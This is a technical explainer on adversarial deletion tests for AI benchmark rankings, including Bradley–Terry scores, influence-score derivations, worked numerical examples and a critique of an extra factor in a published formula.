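# Adversarial item deletion: how many questions must be removed to reverse a benchmark's model ordering

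## What the deletion test asks, and the tools it uses

Adversarial item deletion measures how much of a benchmark's data a ranking of AI models depends on. A benchmark is a set of test questions, or a collection of people's judgments of answers, for comparing models. A leaderboard lists the models in order of their results. The method starts with one claim from a leaderboard, usually that model A ranks above model B. An analyst removes the data that most favour A until B ranks higher, then reports how much they had to remove.

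For example, on a benchmark of 1,000 questions, model A might answer 712 correctly and model B 705. Both models are right on 662 questions and both are wrong on 245. On the other 93, only one model is right: A on 50 and B on 43. Only these *discordant items* affect which model leads. Deleting seven of A's 50 produces a tie, and deleting eight puts B ahead by 705 to 704. The *deletion count* is 8, and the *deletion fraction* is 8 in 1,000, or 0.8 percent. Here 8 is the true minimum, because each deletion can shrink A's lead by at most one answer. On larger data sets, analysts often know only the smallest set they have found, and the true minimum may be lower.

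The deletion is "adversarial" because the analyst has already seen the results and picks the questions whose removal weakens the conclusion most. Eight questions drawn at random would almost never have the same effect, because all eight would have to come from A's 50, and the odds against that are about 45 billion to one.

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) distinguish their question from research on manipulation, in which people add false votes to a leaderboard to push a favoured model up. Their test begins after data collection has ended and "does not require adversarial intent" from anybody who voted.

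### Complete grids and sparse comparisons

An *item* is one question or prompt, together with every score or vote on it. On a conventional benchmark every model answers every item, so the results form a *complete grid*, a table with one row per item, one column per model, and every cell filled. To compare A with B by number of correct answers, an analyst needs only their two columns.

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a public website where a visitor types a prompt, two models answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer or declares a tie. Each such judgment is a *vote*. In some data sets, an AI model judges instead of a person. Each vote covers only two of the site's many models, so the result is a set of *sparse comparisons*, with most of the cells in a complete grid left empty.

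The platform's own paper, *Chatbot Arena* (2024), reports 243,329 votes on 50 models as of January 2024. By September, the totals had reached 1,374,996 votes and 129 models, according to *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024). Visitors had compared only 3,455 of the 8,256 possible pairs, but the leaderboard still had to rank all 129 models in a single order.

Chatbot Arena ranks models using a statistical method that accounts for the strength of their opponents. The simplest alternative, which *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) calls naive, would be to rank models by the share of votes they win. But a model that happens to meet weak opponents will win more often than an equally good model that meets strong ones.

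### The Bradley–Terry model

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model of paired comparisons in 1952. It gives each competitor i a score, θᵢ, and makes the chance of winning depend on the difference between two scores:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − θⱼ)))

Two competitors with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of winning. As one's score advantage over the other grows, its chance of winning rises towards 100 percent. The *score gap* is the leading model's estimated score minus the rival's, so the ordering reverses when this gap goes from positive to negative.

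Analysts estimate the scores by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. They take the logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to each recorded outcome, add these up over all votes, and find the scores that maximize the sum. The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score would leave every probability unchanged, and the votes cannot determine the overall level. Analysts usually fix one model's score to set that level. Huang and colleagues set Mixtral-8x7b-instruct to 0, and Chatbot Arena stretches and shifts the scores for display so that the same model has a score of 1,114, but neither choice affects the order.

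Suppose an analyst treats each of the 93 discordant items in the 1,000-question benchmark as a vote, with A winning 50 and B winning 43. With only these two models, the maximum-likelihood score gap is ln(50/43), or about 0.151. Converting this gap to a probability gives 1/(1 + exp(−0.151)), or about 0.538. This is the estimated probability that A beats B on an item where they differ, and it equals A's share of the 93 items.

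With two competitors, then, the Bradley–Terry model adds nothing to a count of wins. It becomes useful with many competitors, because score gaps add up across a chain of comparisons. If A's score is 0.3 above C's and C's is 0.2 above B's, A's is 0.5 above B's, and the formula gives A a 62 percent chance of beating B even if no visitor ever compared the two. *The Leaderboard Illusion* points out that this works only if matchups link every model to every other, directly or through intermediaries. If the models fell into two groups with no matchups between them, the votes would not show how one group's scores compared with the other's. Bradley–Terry also assumes that the comparisons are an unbiased sample.

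The same linkage complicates deletion. Suppose B once lost to C. Deleting that vote raises B's estimated score and so narrows A's lead, even though the vote didn't involve A. An analyst looking for the votes that A's lead depends on therefore has to consider every vote in the data set, and Huang and colleagues allow the deletion of votes between any two models.

The 1952 formula does not account for ties, which made up 20.4 percent of the Chatbot Arena votes in the September 2024 count. The platform counts each tie as half a win and half a loss for each side.

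### Influence scores and the problem of searching

Subtraction is enough to find the deletion count on a complete grid with two columns. With sparse comparisons, each deletion can shift many scores at once, so subtraction no longer works. To learn a deletion's effect with certainty, the analyst does a *refit*, estimating the ranking again, exactly, on the remaining data.

One refit takes little compute, but there are too many candidate sets to try them all. Huang and colleagues worked with 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena. There are about 1.65 billion ways to choose two of those votes, and a computer doing a thousand refits a second could try them all in 19 days. There are about 1.08 × 10⁴¹ ways to choose ten, which would take more than 10³⁰ years at the same speed.

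Influence scores avoid most of this work. Suppose every vote has a weight of 1, so that deleting a vote sets its weight to 0. A vote can also have a weight in between, such as 0.9 or 0.5, and the score gap changes smoothly as the weight changes. The *influence score* of a vote is the estimated rate, at full weight, at which the gap changes as the vote gains weight. If that rate holds down to a weight of 0, deleting the vote should change the gap by about minus the influence score.

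In the example above, each of A's 50 winning items has an influence score of 0.02. The approximation predicts that deleting one will reduce the gap from 0.151 to 0.131, which matches the refit. For eight deletions, it predicts a gap of −0.009, but the refit gives −0.024. The approximation correctly predicts the reversal but underestimates its size, because the slope changes as items are deleted.

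The analyst fits the ranking once, computes an influence score for every vote, and uses the scores to select the votes whose deletion would most reduce the leader's advantage. The analyst then refits the ranking without those votes to check whether the order reverses. Huang and colleagues ran this check for both first place and the top five places on about 50,000 votes in under three minutes on a personal computer. Because they refit each time, every reversal they report is real, but their procedure can still miss a reversal, or a smaller set of votes that would have produced the same one.

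### From microcredit to language models

The method comes from work on the reliability of economic studies. In *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2021, first posted in 2020) asked whether dropping a very small part of a study's data could overturn its conclusion. They named their measure the Approximate Maximum Influence Perturbation. It is "maximum" because it considers the worst possible choice of data to drop, and "approximate" because it uses influence scores instead of a full search.

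They asked because a government that reads a study will apply its findings to people who differ at least slightly from those in the sample. Some households also refuse to answer or cannot be found, and they may not be typical. If a handful of observations decides the result, small differences like these might have reversed it. In slides for a talk on the paper, Giordano, Meager and Broderick (2022) use the example of a farmer who needs 170 bushels an acre to make a profit and harvests 200. The farmer makes the profit whichever plots produced it, but a distant friend thinking of copying the farmer's methods has more cause to worry if a few plots made the difference.

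Their best-known example is a randomized trial of microcredit, or small loans to poor households, in Mexico. The trial covered about 16,500 households and compared the business profits of those in areas that gained access to loans with those of a control group. The estimated effect was a loss of 4.55 US dollars per two weeks, adjusted for purchasing power, with a standard error of 5.88. Because the estimate was smaller than its standard error, it was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

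Broderick and colleagues then computed an influence score for every household. One household's score predicted that deleting it would raise the estimate by 4.95, enough to make the estimate positive. When they removed that household and reran the regression, the estimate rose almost exactly as predicted, to a gain of 0.4 dollars (standard error 3.19). Removing 15 households produced a statistically significant gain of 7.03 dollars (standard error 2.55). They could not have tested every possible set of 15 here either, since Giordano and colleagues put the number of ways to choose 15 households from the trial's 16,560 at about 1.5 × 10⁵¹.

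Removing the 15 households gives better evidence than removing the single household, though the latter result is more striking. The original estimate was too imprecise to settle the sign of the effect, so changing it from −4.55 to 0.4 doesn't contradict anything the trial had established. Removing the 15, less than 0.1 percent of the sample, does change the conclusion, from no clear effect to a significant gain.

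*Robustifying likelihoods by optimistically re-weighting data* (2023) reproduced the one-household result and also found that deletions could push the estimate the other way, to a significant loss of 6.01 dollars. It attributed the instability to a small number of households with outlying profits. Removing one household out of 16,500 cut the standard error from 5.88 to 3.19, which supports this explanation. However, instability can also occur without outliers. Broderick and colleagues simulated regressions with a correct model and normally distributed errors, and for some of these their approximation still predicted that removing less than 1 percent of the points would change the estimate's sign.

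The economics paper appeared in two parts in *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society A* in 2026, according to Giordano's *Publications and preprints*. By then Broderick had already applied the method to language models with Jenny Huang, Yunyi Shen and Dennis Wei, in a paper they presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026. They removed votes instead of households, and looked at the score gap between models instead of the effect of a loan. The mathematics needed little change, because the Bradley–Terry model is a form of logistic regression, for which statisticians have had an influence formula since 1981. In one Chatbot Arena data set, removing two votes changed which model ranked first.

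The original worry about populations also applies to model rankings. According to the abstract for a 2026 keynote on this work at ICML, a machine-learning conference, the tasks behind a ranking are not a perfect random sample of future tasks. People who consult a leaderboard usually want to know which model will do better on their own work, but the prompts that visitors typed into a website may differ from that work in ways nobody has measured.

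## Choosing the conclusion, the unit to delete and the scoring rule

Before deleting anything, the analyst must choose which claim about the ranking to test, whether to remove single votes or whole items, and which rule turns the results into a ranking. Any of these choices can change the deletion count, so readers need to know them to interpret it.

### One pair, the top model or the top-k set

The narrowest conclusion is that model A ranks above model B. The analyst looks for the smallest deletion that lifts B's score above A's, ignoring the other models. This suits a reader who is choosing between two products. The claim that A is the best model of all is easier to overturn, because it fails if any other model scores higher. Its deletion count is the smallest number of questions that must be removed for at least one other model to overtake A.

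The *top-k set* is the k highest-ranked models, in any order. The top-five set changes if the fifth and sixth models swap places, but not if the first and third do. Huang and colleagues call a leaderboard top-k robust at level α if deleting up to a fraction α of the votes cannot change this set.

They also prove that an analyst can check whether a deletion changes the top-k set by testing one pair of models at a time. If k of the M models on a leaderboard each outscore all the others, those k models are the top-k set. To change the set, a deletion must therefore reverse at least one pair made up of a model in the set and a model outside it. There are k(M − k) such pairs, so a leaderboard of 64 models has 63 pairs to check for first place and 295 for the top five. Huang and colleagues start with the pair that has the smallest score gap and stop at the first reversal.

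Each value of k involves a different boundary in the ranking, and the top k models do not become steadily easier or harder to change as k grows. On Chatbot Arena, the smallest deletions that Huang and colleagues found were 2 votes to change first place, 29 to change the top three and 3 to change the top five.

A conclusion can also take statistical uncertainty into account. Chatbot Arena publishes a second ranking based on confidence intervals, in which a model's rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. Several models can share first place, and Huang and colleagues count any model joining or leaving that group as a change. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, set a stricter condition, that the rising model's interval must end up entirely above the falling model's.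 At the boundary between 22nd and 23rd place on Chatbot Arena, the smallest set of votes they found for an ordinary reversal had 2 votes, and the smallest for a strict reversal had 19. The strict condition is asymmetric because it requires the rising model to finish with a clear lead, even though the falling model may never have had one.

### Votes or whole items

Huang and colleagues delete individual votes. On Chatbot Arena this is probably close to deleting items, because visitors write their own prompts and most prompts are likely to have only one vote.

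MT-bench, by contrast, has 80 multi-turn questions, for which Huang and colleagues used 3,355 expert votes, or about 42 per question. Deleting one question removes all of its votes, including votes against A and votes on other pairs of models.

Suppose a benchmark has 80 items with 42 votes on each, all comparing A with B. A wins 1,695 votes and B wins 1,665, a lead of 30. Deleting 31 of A's winning votes puts B ahead. Suppose also that the items most favourable to A each split 24 to 18. Deleting one of them removes 24 votes for A but also 18 for B, so the lead shrinks by only 6. Five deletions produce a tie and the sixth puts B ahead. Both counts are minimums, but the 31 votes are 0.9 percent of all votes, while the 6 items are 7.5 percent of the benchmark and contain 252 votes.

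There is no general way to convert one count into the other. Deleting an item removes all its votes, so if deleting a set of items reverses the order, the minimum number of votes is at most the total number of votes on those items. The minimum number of votes doesn't set a similar limit on the number of items, because the 31 votes might lie on 31 different items, and deleting those items in full might leave A ahead.

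An analyst should delete votes if they suspect that a few careless or unusual voters decided the result, and items if they worry that the benchmark's designers could easily have picked other questions. A confusing question can affect every vote on it, so 42 votes on one question are weaker evidence than 42 votes on 42 questions. Oyarhoseini and colleagues acknowledge that their measures of uncertainty do not capture this dependence between votes on the same question.

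When models attempt each question more than once, a single attempt can also be the unit deleted. In *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling*, Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on 30 questions from each of four mathematics competitions, and each model made 80 attempts at each question. That gives 48,000 outcomes per competition. Deleting a question removes 1,600 of them, compared with one for deleting an attempt.

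### The exact answer for accuracy

On a complete grid, the simplest scoring rule is accuracy, the share of items a model answers correctly. If only A is right on b items and only B is right on c, A leads by b − c correct answers.

As in the example of 712 against 705 correct answers, each deletion can shrink this lead by at most one, and deleting one of A's b items does so. After d deletions, then, the lead is at least b − c − d. B is strictly ahead only when the lead is −1 or lower, which requires d to be at least b − c + 1. Deleting that many of A's b items is enough, so this is the true minimum:

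deletion count = b − c + 1

deletion fraction = (b − c + 1) / N = accuracy gap + 1/N

Here N is the number of items, and the formula applies only when c is at least 1. If c is 0, B is never right where A is wrong, so no deletion can put B ahead, and removing all b items only produces a tie.

The running example is a benchmark of 1,000 items on which A answers 820 correctly and B answers 800. The number of deletions needed to put B ahead is 820 − 800 + 1 = 21, or 2.1 percent of the items. The two models could disagree on few or many items and still have these totals, so the example has two versions.

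| | Low disagreement | High disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 795 | 630 |
| Only A right (b) | 25 | 190 |
| Only B right (c) | 5 | 170 |
| Both wrong | 175 | 10 |
| Deletions needed to put B ahead | 21 | 21 |

The 21 deletions remove 84 percent of the items that only A got right in the low-disagreement version and 11 percent in the high-disagreement version. The number of deletions is the same in both, even though A's lead is statistically significant only in the first.

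The formula also covers first place and the top-k set, because b − c is the difference in correct answers. For first place, the runner-up is the rival that needs the fewest deletions. Changing the top-k set takes one more deletion than the number of correct answers separating the k-th model from the next one. In both cases, the lower model must be right on at least one item that the higher one missed.

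### Graded scores

Many benchmarks give partial credit or have a judge mark each answer on a scale. For these benchmarks, the analyst subtracts B's score from A's on every item and adds up the differences to get A's total lead. To find the deletion count, the analyst sorts the differences from largest to smallest and removes items in that order until the sum of the removed differences exceeds the lead.

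For example, on 100 items marked from 0 to 10, A might score 742 points and B 720. If the largest differences in A's favour are 6, 5, 5, 4 and 4, removing the first four items cuts A's lead from 22 points to 2. Removing the fifth puts B ahead by 2, so the count is 5.

Taking the largest difference each time is a greedy procedure, meaning that it makes the best single choice at each step without looking ahead. Greedy procedures can fail, but this one gives the true minimum. The four largest differences remove only 20 of the 22 points, and no other four items can remove more, so deleting four items cannot reverse the order. This argument works because deleting one item doesn't change another item's difference. It would fail on a benchmark that averages accuracy within each subject and then averages the subjects, because deleting one history question gives every remaining history question more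 weight.

Graded scores also allow a quick lower bound on the number of deletions, because an item scored from 0 to 1 can contribute at most 1 to the lead. In Hariri and colleagues' data, a model's score on a question is the share of its 80 attempts that succeeded. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, the best model, Qwen3-Thinking, averaged 0.875 and the runner-up, Qwen3-4B, averaged 0.772. Over 30 questions the lead is about 3.1, so reversing it takes at least four deletions, or 13 percent of the test. The true minimum may be higher, because it depends on how the lead is spread over the questions.

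### Bradley–Terry scores on a complete grid

An analyst might instead rank the models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the same data, with each item treated as a round of comparisons between every pair of the M models. A model that is right beats every model that is wrong, and two models with the same result tie. If each tie counts as half a win for both sides, the Bradley–Terry ranking is the same as the accuracy ranking, and the deletion count is still b − c + 1.

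The proof begins with a single item that r of the M models answer correctly. A correct model beats the M − r models that are wrong and ties with the other r − 1 that are right. A wrong model ties with the other M − r − 1 wrong ones and beats nobody. Their win totals on the item are:

correct model: (M − r) + (r − 1)/2

wrong model: (M − r − 1)/2

Subtracting the second line from the first gives M/2. The number of correct models, r, cancels out, so easy and hard items count equally. Each discordant item changes the win difference between A and B by M/2, in favour of the model that answers correctly. Items on which A and B agree do not change it. Over the whole benchmark, A's lead in wins is (M/2)(b − c), which has the same sign as its lead in accuracy.

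On a complete grid, Bradley–Terry scores put the models in the same order as their win totals. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, note that the maximum-likelihood scores make each competitor's expected number of wins equal to its observed number. If model A has a higher score than model B, its fitted chance of beating each third model is higher than B's, and its chance of beating B is above one half. Because A and B face the same opponents equally often, A's expected wins are higher than B's, and so are its observed wins. By the same reasoning, equal scores mean equal wins. Butler and Whelan call this agreement under a balanced schedule a familiar result.

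Deleting whole items keeps the schedule balanced, because every pair of models loses the same number of comparisons. The equivalence therefore still holds after each deletion, and 21 remains the true minimum in both versions of the running example. With ten models in the grid, each discordant item deleted cuts A's lead over B by five wins. A starts 100 wins ahead, is level after 20 deletions, and is five behind after 21. Adding an eleventh model would change the win totals, but reversing the order would still take 21 deletions.

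The result about win totals also covers complete data that are not simply right or wrong. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) compares every pair of models on the same prompts and splits each tie equally before fitting Bradley–Terry scores. With such data, an analyst can work out each model's wins on each prompt, subtract B's from A's, and sort the prompts by the difference, as for graded scores. The deletion count is exact again, but it may now depend on the other models. If A's answer is the best of five on some prompt and B's is the worst, with no ties, deleting that prompt removes four wins from A's lead, even if A's answer was only slightly better than B's.

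### What happens to ties

A benchmark with right-or-wrong scores produces many ties. In the low-disagreement version of the running example, A and B tie on 970 of the 1,000 items. Chatbot Arena counts a tie as half a win for each model. According to Huang and colleagues, it does this by giving each win or loss a weight of 2 and entering each tie twice with a weight of 1, once as a win for each model. Halving all the weights would leave the fitted scores unchanged.

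The platform's developers also suggested the simpler alternative of dropping ties. With only two models, this can't change the order, but it greatly changes the score gap. Without ties, A's score gap is ln(25/5), or 1.61, in the low-disagreement version and ln(190/170), or 0.11, in the high-disagreement one. When ties count as half a win, A has 510 wins and B 490 in both versions, and the gap is 0.04 in each. Dropping ties can also inflate the deletion fraction if the analyst divides by the number of remaining comparisons. In the low-disagreement version, the same 21 deletions are 2.1 percent of all items but 70 percent of the 30 discordant items.

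With three or more models, dropping ties can reverse their order. Hariri and colleagues constructed an example with eight questions and three models, A, B and C. A alone is right on three questions, A and B on three more, and B and C on the last two, so A has six correct answers, B five and C two. When ties are dropped, A beats B by 3 to 2 and C by 6 to 2, while B beats C by 3 to 0. The Bradley–Terry scores then put B ahead of A by only about 0.03, although A has higher accuracy and beats B head to head.

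B gains from its unbeaten record against C. C is never right where B is wrong, and the data no longer include the five questions on which B and C tie, which would have made that record less one-sided. Dropping ties also leaves the pairs with different numbers of comparisons: five for A and B, eight for A and C, and three for B and C. The schedule is no longer balanced, so the proof for the complete grid does not apply. Without C in the data, A would lead B.

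The conclusion to test and the number of deletions needed to reverse it depend on the ranking. By accuracy, A beats B, and the formula gives 3 − 2 + 1 = 2 deletions. With ties dropped, B beats A, and deleting one of the two questions that B and C got right is enough to reverse that. Hariri and colleagues show that repeating the eight questions any number of times leaves both rankings unchanged, so collecting more questions of the same kinds would not resolve the disagreement. They also checked every smaller case by computer and found that three models with distinct accuracies and finite Bradley–Terry scores cannot produce such a conflict with fewer than eight questions.

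On real data, the treatment of ties seems to have a modest effect on rankings. Hariri and colleagues found that Bradley–Terry without ties matched the accuracy ranking of all 20 models on only one of the four mathematics tests, but most of the 72 ranking methods they compared gave similar orders. *Bradley-Terry Rankings for Recommender Systems Across Dataset Taxonomies* (2026), which also had a complete set of comparisons, found very similar rankings with and without ties. Including ties narrowed the gaps between neighbouring scores, as in the running example. A deletion test depends on these gaps, so a treatment of ties that barely changes the ranking may still change the number of questions that must be removed to reverse it.

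Some statistical models assign a probability to ties. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* describes two, the Rao–Kupper model and Davidson's model, in which a tie becomes more likely as two scores get closer. According to Butler and Whelan, fitting Davidson's model makes each competitor's expected points equal its observed points, with a tie counting as half a point. On a complete grid, the model must therefore give the accuracy order. It did so on all four of Hariri and colleagues' tests, and the Rao–Kupper model did so on two. Butler and Whelan point out that counting a tie as half a win violates the assumption that every comparison has one of two outcomes, but that it can work well for estimating strengths, which is what a deletion test needs.

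When ties count as half-wins, a tied vote can also lower a model's score. A strong model that ties with a weak one earns half a win where the fitted scores predicted nearly a whole one, so deleting that vote raises the strong model's score. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) describes the same effect in rating systems that update after every vote, where a draw moves points from the higher-rated model to the lower-rated one. Those systems process votes chronologically, so deleting an early vote requires recalculating all the later updates.

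The way software stores ties can also cause mistakes. Oyarhoseini and colleagues turn every vote into two rows, each recording a win for one side. They add the two rows' influence scores and always delete the rows together. A program that treated the rows separately could delete half of a tie and leave a clear win that no voter recorded.

### Why sparse comparisons need influence scores

On a complete grid, all models face the same opponents, so a win counts the same against any of them. When comparisons are sparse, models face different opponents. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) describes ranking by number of wins as a strong norm in balanced tournaments and presents the Bradley–Terry model as a natural way to extend it to unbalanced ones. The fitted scores still make each model's expected wins equal its observed wins, but the order of the scores may differ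 from the order of the win totals.

Suppose, for example, that A has beaten C in 90 of 120 votes and B has beaten C in 10 of 14, with no votes between A and B. The odds are 3 to 1 for A against C and 2.5 to 1 for B against C, so A has the higher Bradley–Terry score. Deleting one of B's four losses reverses the order, because it raises B's odds against C to 10 to 3, or 3.33 to 1. An analyst who removed only A's wins would need 16 deletions, and applying the accuracy formula to the win totals would give 90 − 10 + 1 = 81.

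One of B's losses has so much more effect than one of A's wins because B has only 14 votes. The votes that decide a ranking can also involve models far from the top. The two votes whose removal changed first place on Chatbot Arena were losses by a leading GPT-4 model to Vicuna-13b and Stripedhyena-nous-7b, which both rank far lower.

Deleting single votes causes the same difficulty even when the data start out balanced, since the first deletion leaves one pair with fewer comparisons than the rest. Deletions can also leave a score without a finite value. Butler and Whelan cite Lester Ford's 1957 proof that finite scores exist only if the competitors cannot be split into two groups such that one group won every game between them. If a weak model has beaten the others only once, deleting that vote sends its estimated score to minus infinity. In their tennis data, Huang and colleagues kept only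 players with at least 20 matches so that a small deletion could not erase someone's whole record.

A vote's effect on the score gap depends on which models were compared, how surprising the result was and how many other votes affect the same scores. It also changes as the analyst deletes other votes. Sorting by a fixed difference therefore no longer gives the exact answer, and the analyst has to estimate each vote's effect with influence scores.

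## Computing how much each item favours one model

Differentiating the equation that determines the fitted Bradley–Terry scores gives a single formula for the influence score of every vote in the data set, including votes between models other than A and B. An item's influence score is the sum of its votes' influence scores.

### Votes as rows of a logistic regression

Logistic regression predicts a yes-or-no outcome from a set of numbers. It multiplies each number by a coefficient, adds up the products, and turns the total into a probability using the same curve as the Bradley–Terry formula, 1 / (1 + exp(−total)).

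To put votes in this form, the analyst builds a table X with one row per vote and one column per model. The row for vote n, xₙ, has +1 in one model's column, −1 in its opponent's, and 0 elsewhere. The outcome yₙ is 1 if the model marked +1 won and 0 if it lost. The regression coefficients, θ, are the models' scores. Multiplying xₙ by θ gives the difference between the two opponents' scores, so the regression's probability, pₙ, is the Bradley–Terry probability that the model marked +1 wins.

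Either model can have the +1, as long as yₙ refers to the same model. The analyst fixes one model's score at 0 by leaving out its column, because otherwise the matrix in the formula below would have no inverse.

### Deriving the influence score

Give each vote a weight wₙ, starting at 1. The logarithm of the probability of one recorded outcome changes with the score difference at the rate yₙ − pₙ. After a win this is 1 − pₙ, so a higher score for the winner makes the result more probable. After a loss it is −pₙ. At the maximum-likelihood scores, these pulls balance for every model:

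Σ wₙ(yₙ − pₙ)xₙ = 0

With all weights at 1, this is the condition that each model's expected wins equal its observed wins.

Now suppose the weight of vote n rises slightly. Its own term disturbs the balance at the rate (yₙ − pₙ)xₙ, and the scores have to move to restore it. As they move, every fitted probability changes too. The probability for a vote changes with its score difference at the rate p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for an even match and falls towards 0 as the match becomes one-sided. Let V be the matrix with these rates on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A small change in the scores, Δθ, then lowers the sum by XᵀVX Δθ. The two effects must cancel, so:

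XᵀVX · ∂θ/∂wₙ = xₙ(yₙ − pₙ)

∂θ/∂wₙ = (XᵀVX)⁻¹xₙ(yₙ − pₙ)

This gives the effect on every model's score. The deletion test needs only the gap between the leader i and the rival j. Let eᵢ be a column of zeros with a 1 in model i's position. Then:

influence of vote n on θᵢ − θⱼ = (eᵢ − eⱼ)ᵀ(XᵀVX)⁻¹xₙ(yₙ − pₙ)

On the benchmark where A won 50 of the 93 discordant items, p is 50/93 and XᵀVX is a single number, 93 × (50/93) × (43/93) = 23.1. Each of A's wins therefore has an influence of (43/93)/23.1 = 0.02, the value used earlier.

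The formula multiplies two quantities. The first, (eᵢ − eⱼ)ᵀ(XᵀVX)⁻¹xₙ, measures how strongly the vote affects the gap between models i and j. It depends on which models the vote compared and on how many other votes connect them, but not on which model won. The second, yₙ − pₙ, is the residual, which measures how surprising the result was. For a model with a 90 percent chance of winning, the residual is 0.1 if it wins and −0.9 if it loses.

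The bearing is quick to compute. The analyst solves one set of linear equations, XᵀVX u = eᵢ − eⱼ, to get a number for each model, with 0 for the model whose score is fixed. A vote's bearing is the +1 model's number minus the −1 model's. On a leaderboard of 64 models, the matrix is 63 × 63 however many votes there are, and each vote then needs one subtraction and one multiplication.

### A three-model example

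Suppose A has beaten C 9 times and lost once, while B has beaten C 82 times and lost 10 times. A and B have never been compared directly. If C's score is fixed at 0, A's score is ln 9, or 2.197, and B's is ln 8.2, or 2.104, so A leads by 0.093.

The fitted chance that A beats C is 0.9, so p(1 − p) is 0.09 for each of their ten votes and sums to 0.9. The fitted chance that B beats C is 82/92, or 0.891, and the same sum over their 92 votes is 8.913. Since there are no votes between A and B, XᵀVX has 0.9 and 8.913 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and its inverse has 1.111 and 0.112 on the diagonal. Votes between B and C have a negative bearing because the gap is A's score minus B's.

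| Result | Votes | Residual | Bearing on A's lead | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A beats C | 9 | 0.100 | 1.111 | 1/9 = 0.111 |
| C beats A | 1 | −0.900 | 1.111 | −1 |
| B beats C | 82 | 0.109 | −0.112 | −1/82 = −0.012 |
| C beats B | 10 | −0.891 | −0.112 | 1/10 = 0.100 |

A's wins and B's losses both support A's lead and have similar influence. A's wins are expected, which reduces their influence, but A has so few votes that each one still strongly affects its score. B's losses are surprising, but each is only one of the 92 votes that determine B's score. A's single loss has the largest influence in absolute size, but deleting it would widen A's lead, so it can't help reverse the order.

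The influences of all 102 votes sum to 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0. Influences always sum to zero, because giving every vote the same extra weight does not change the fitted scores. If a program computes influences that do not sum to zero, it contains a mistake.

An A win and a B loss each have an influence greater than the gap of 0.093, so the formula predicts that deleting any one of these 19 votes will put B ahead. Deleting an A win gives a predicted gap of 0.093 − 0.111 = −0.018 and a refitted gap of ln 8 − ln 8.2 = −0.025. Deleting a B loss gives a predicted gap of −0.007 and a refitted gap of ln 9 − ln(82/9) = −0.012. Both predictions have the right sign but understate the change. The deletion count is 1, which is the true minimum, and the deletion fraction is 1 in 102, or about 1 percent.

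### How other votes change the bearing

How much a vote matters depends on the other votes in the data set. Suppose visitors had also compared A with B 86 times and A had won 45. These results fit the existing scores exactly, because 45/41 equals 9/8.2, so A's lead would still be 0.093. But the influence of a win by A over C would fall from 0.111 to 0.004, and that of a loss by B to C from 0.100 to 0.004. Each direct win by A over B would have an influence of 0.021. The true minimum number of deletions needed to reverse the order would rise from one to five.

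An electrical circuit obeys the same equations. Each vote is a wire between two models, with a conductance of p(1 − p). One unit of current enters at A and leaves at B, and a vote's bearing is the voltage across its wire. In the original example, all the current must pass through the low-conductance connection made by A's ten votes and then through C. With 86 direct wires between A and B, about 96 percent of the current flows through them, and the voltage across the other wires drops.

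If a fourth model, D, had votes only against C, it would be on a dead-end branch where no current flows, so its votes would not affect the gap between A and B, whatever their results. They would still count in the total, so adding more of them would lower the deletion fraction without changing how many votes must be removed to reverse A's lead.

The voltage difference is largest between A and B, so a direct vote between them has at least as much bearing as a vote on any other pair. But if A and B are nearly equal, the residual of a direct vote is only about one half. When a strong model loses to a weak one, the residual can be close to 1 in size, which is enough to make up for a smaller bearing. This helps explain how two losses to low-ranked models could decide first place on Chatbot Arena.

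### An extra factor in the published formula

Huang and colleagues multiply the expression above by an additional pₙ(1 − pₙ) and attribute their formula to Pregibon's *Logistic regression diagnostics* (1981). Neither the derivation nor their own general rule for influence scores, when applied to the Bradley–Terry likelihood, produces this factor. Oyarhoseini and colleagues derive the formula without it, as does *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (2026), which studies how easily an outsider can tell whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Its formulas for the slope and curvature of a logistic regression are the same as those used here.

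The factor p(1 − p) may be left over from a common method of fitting logistic regressions. That method multiplies by this factor but also divides the residual by it, so the two cancel.

A program that used the printed formula would shrink every influence score to a quarter of its proper size or less, because p(1 − p) is never more than 0.25. In the three-model example, an A win would score 0.010 instead of 0.111, and the predicted gap after deleting it would be 0.083. The program would therefore predict no reversal, even though deleting one vote is enough to reverse the order.

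The extra factor can also rank votes in the wrong order. Suppose two votes have equal bearing, but in one a 90 percent favourite loses and in the other the models are evenly matched. The correct residuals are 0.9 and 0.5 in size, so the upset matters more. The extra factor changes them to 0.081 and 0.125, which wrongly ranks the upset second.

A refit would still expose any false reversal, but a search with the wrong scores could miss a smaller set that reverses the ordering, so it helps to check which version Huang and colleagues' code computes before reusing it. It is enough to lower one vote's weight from 1 to 0.99, refit, and divide the fall in the gap by 0.01. For an A win in the example, this gives ln(9/8.99)/0.01, or 0.111, which matches the derived formula.

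Two other conventions can cause confusion. In one derivation, Huang and colleagues average the curvature over the N votes instead of summing it, which makes every score N times larger. This doesn't change the order of the votes, but it inflates the predicted effect of deleting them, so deleting an A win in the 102-vote example would appear to cut the lead by 11.3. Their written procedure also selects scores that are "the largest in the negative direction", which is correct if a score measures the effect of deleting a vote. Influence scores as defined here measure the effect of adding weight, so the votes to delete are the ones with the largest positive scores. The sign is easy to check because a direct win by A over B must always have a positive score.

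### From votes to items

The analyst scores an item by adding up the influence scores of its votes. The sum is the rate at which the gap changes when those votes gain weight together, so the predicted effect of deleting the item is the negative of the sum.

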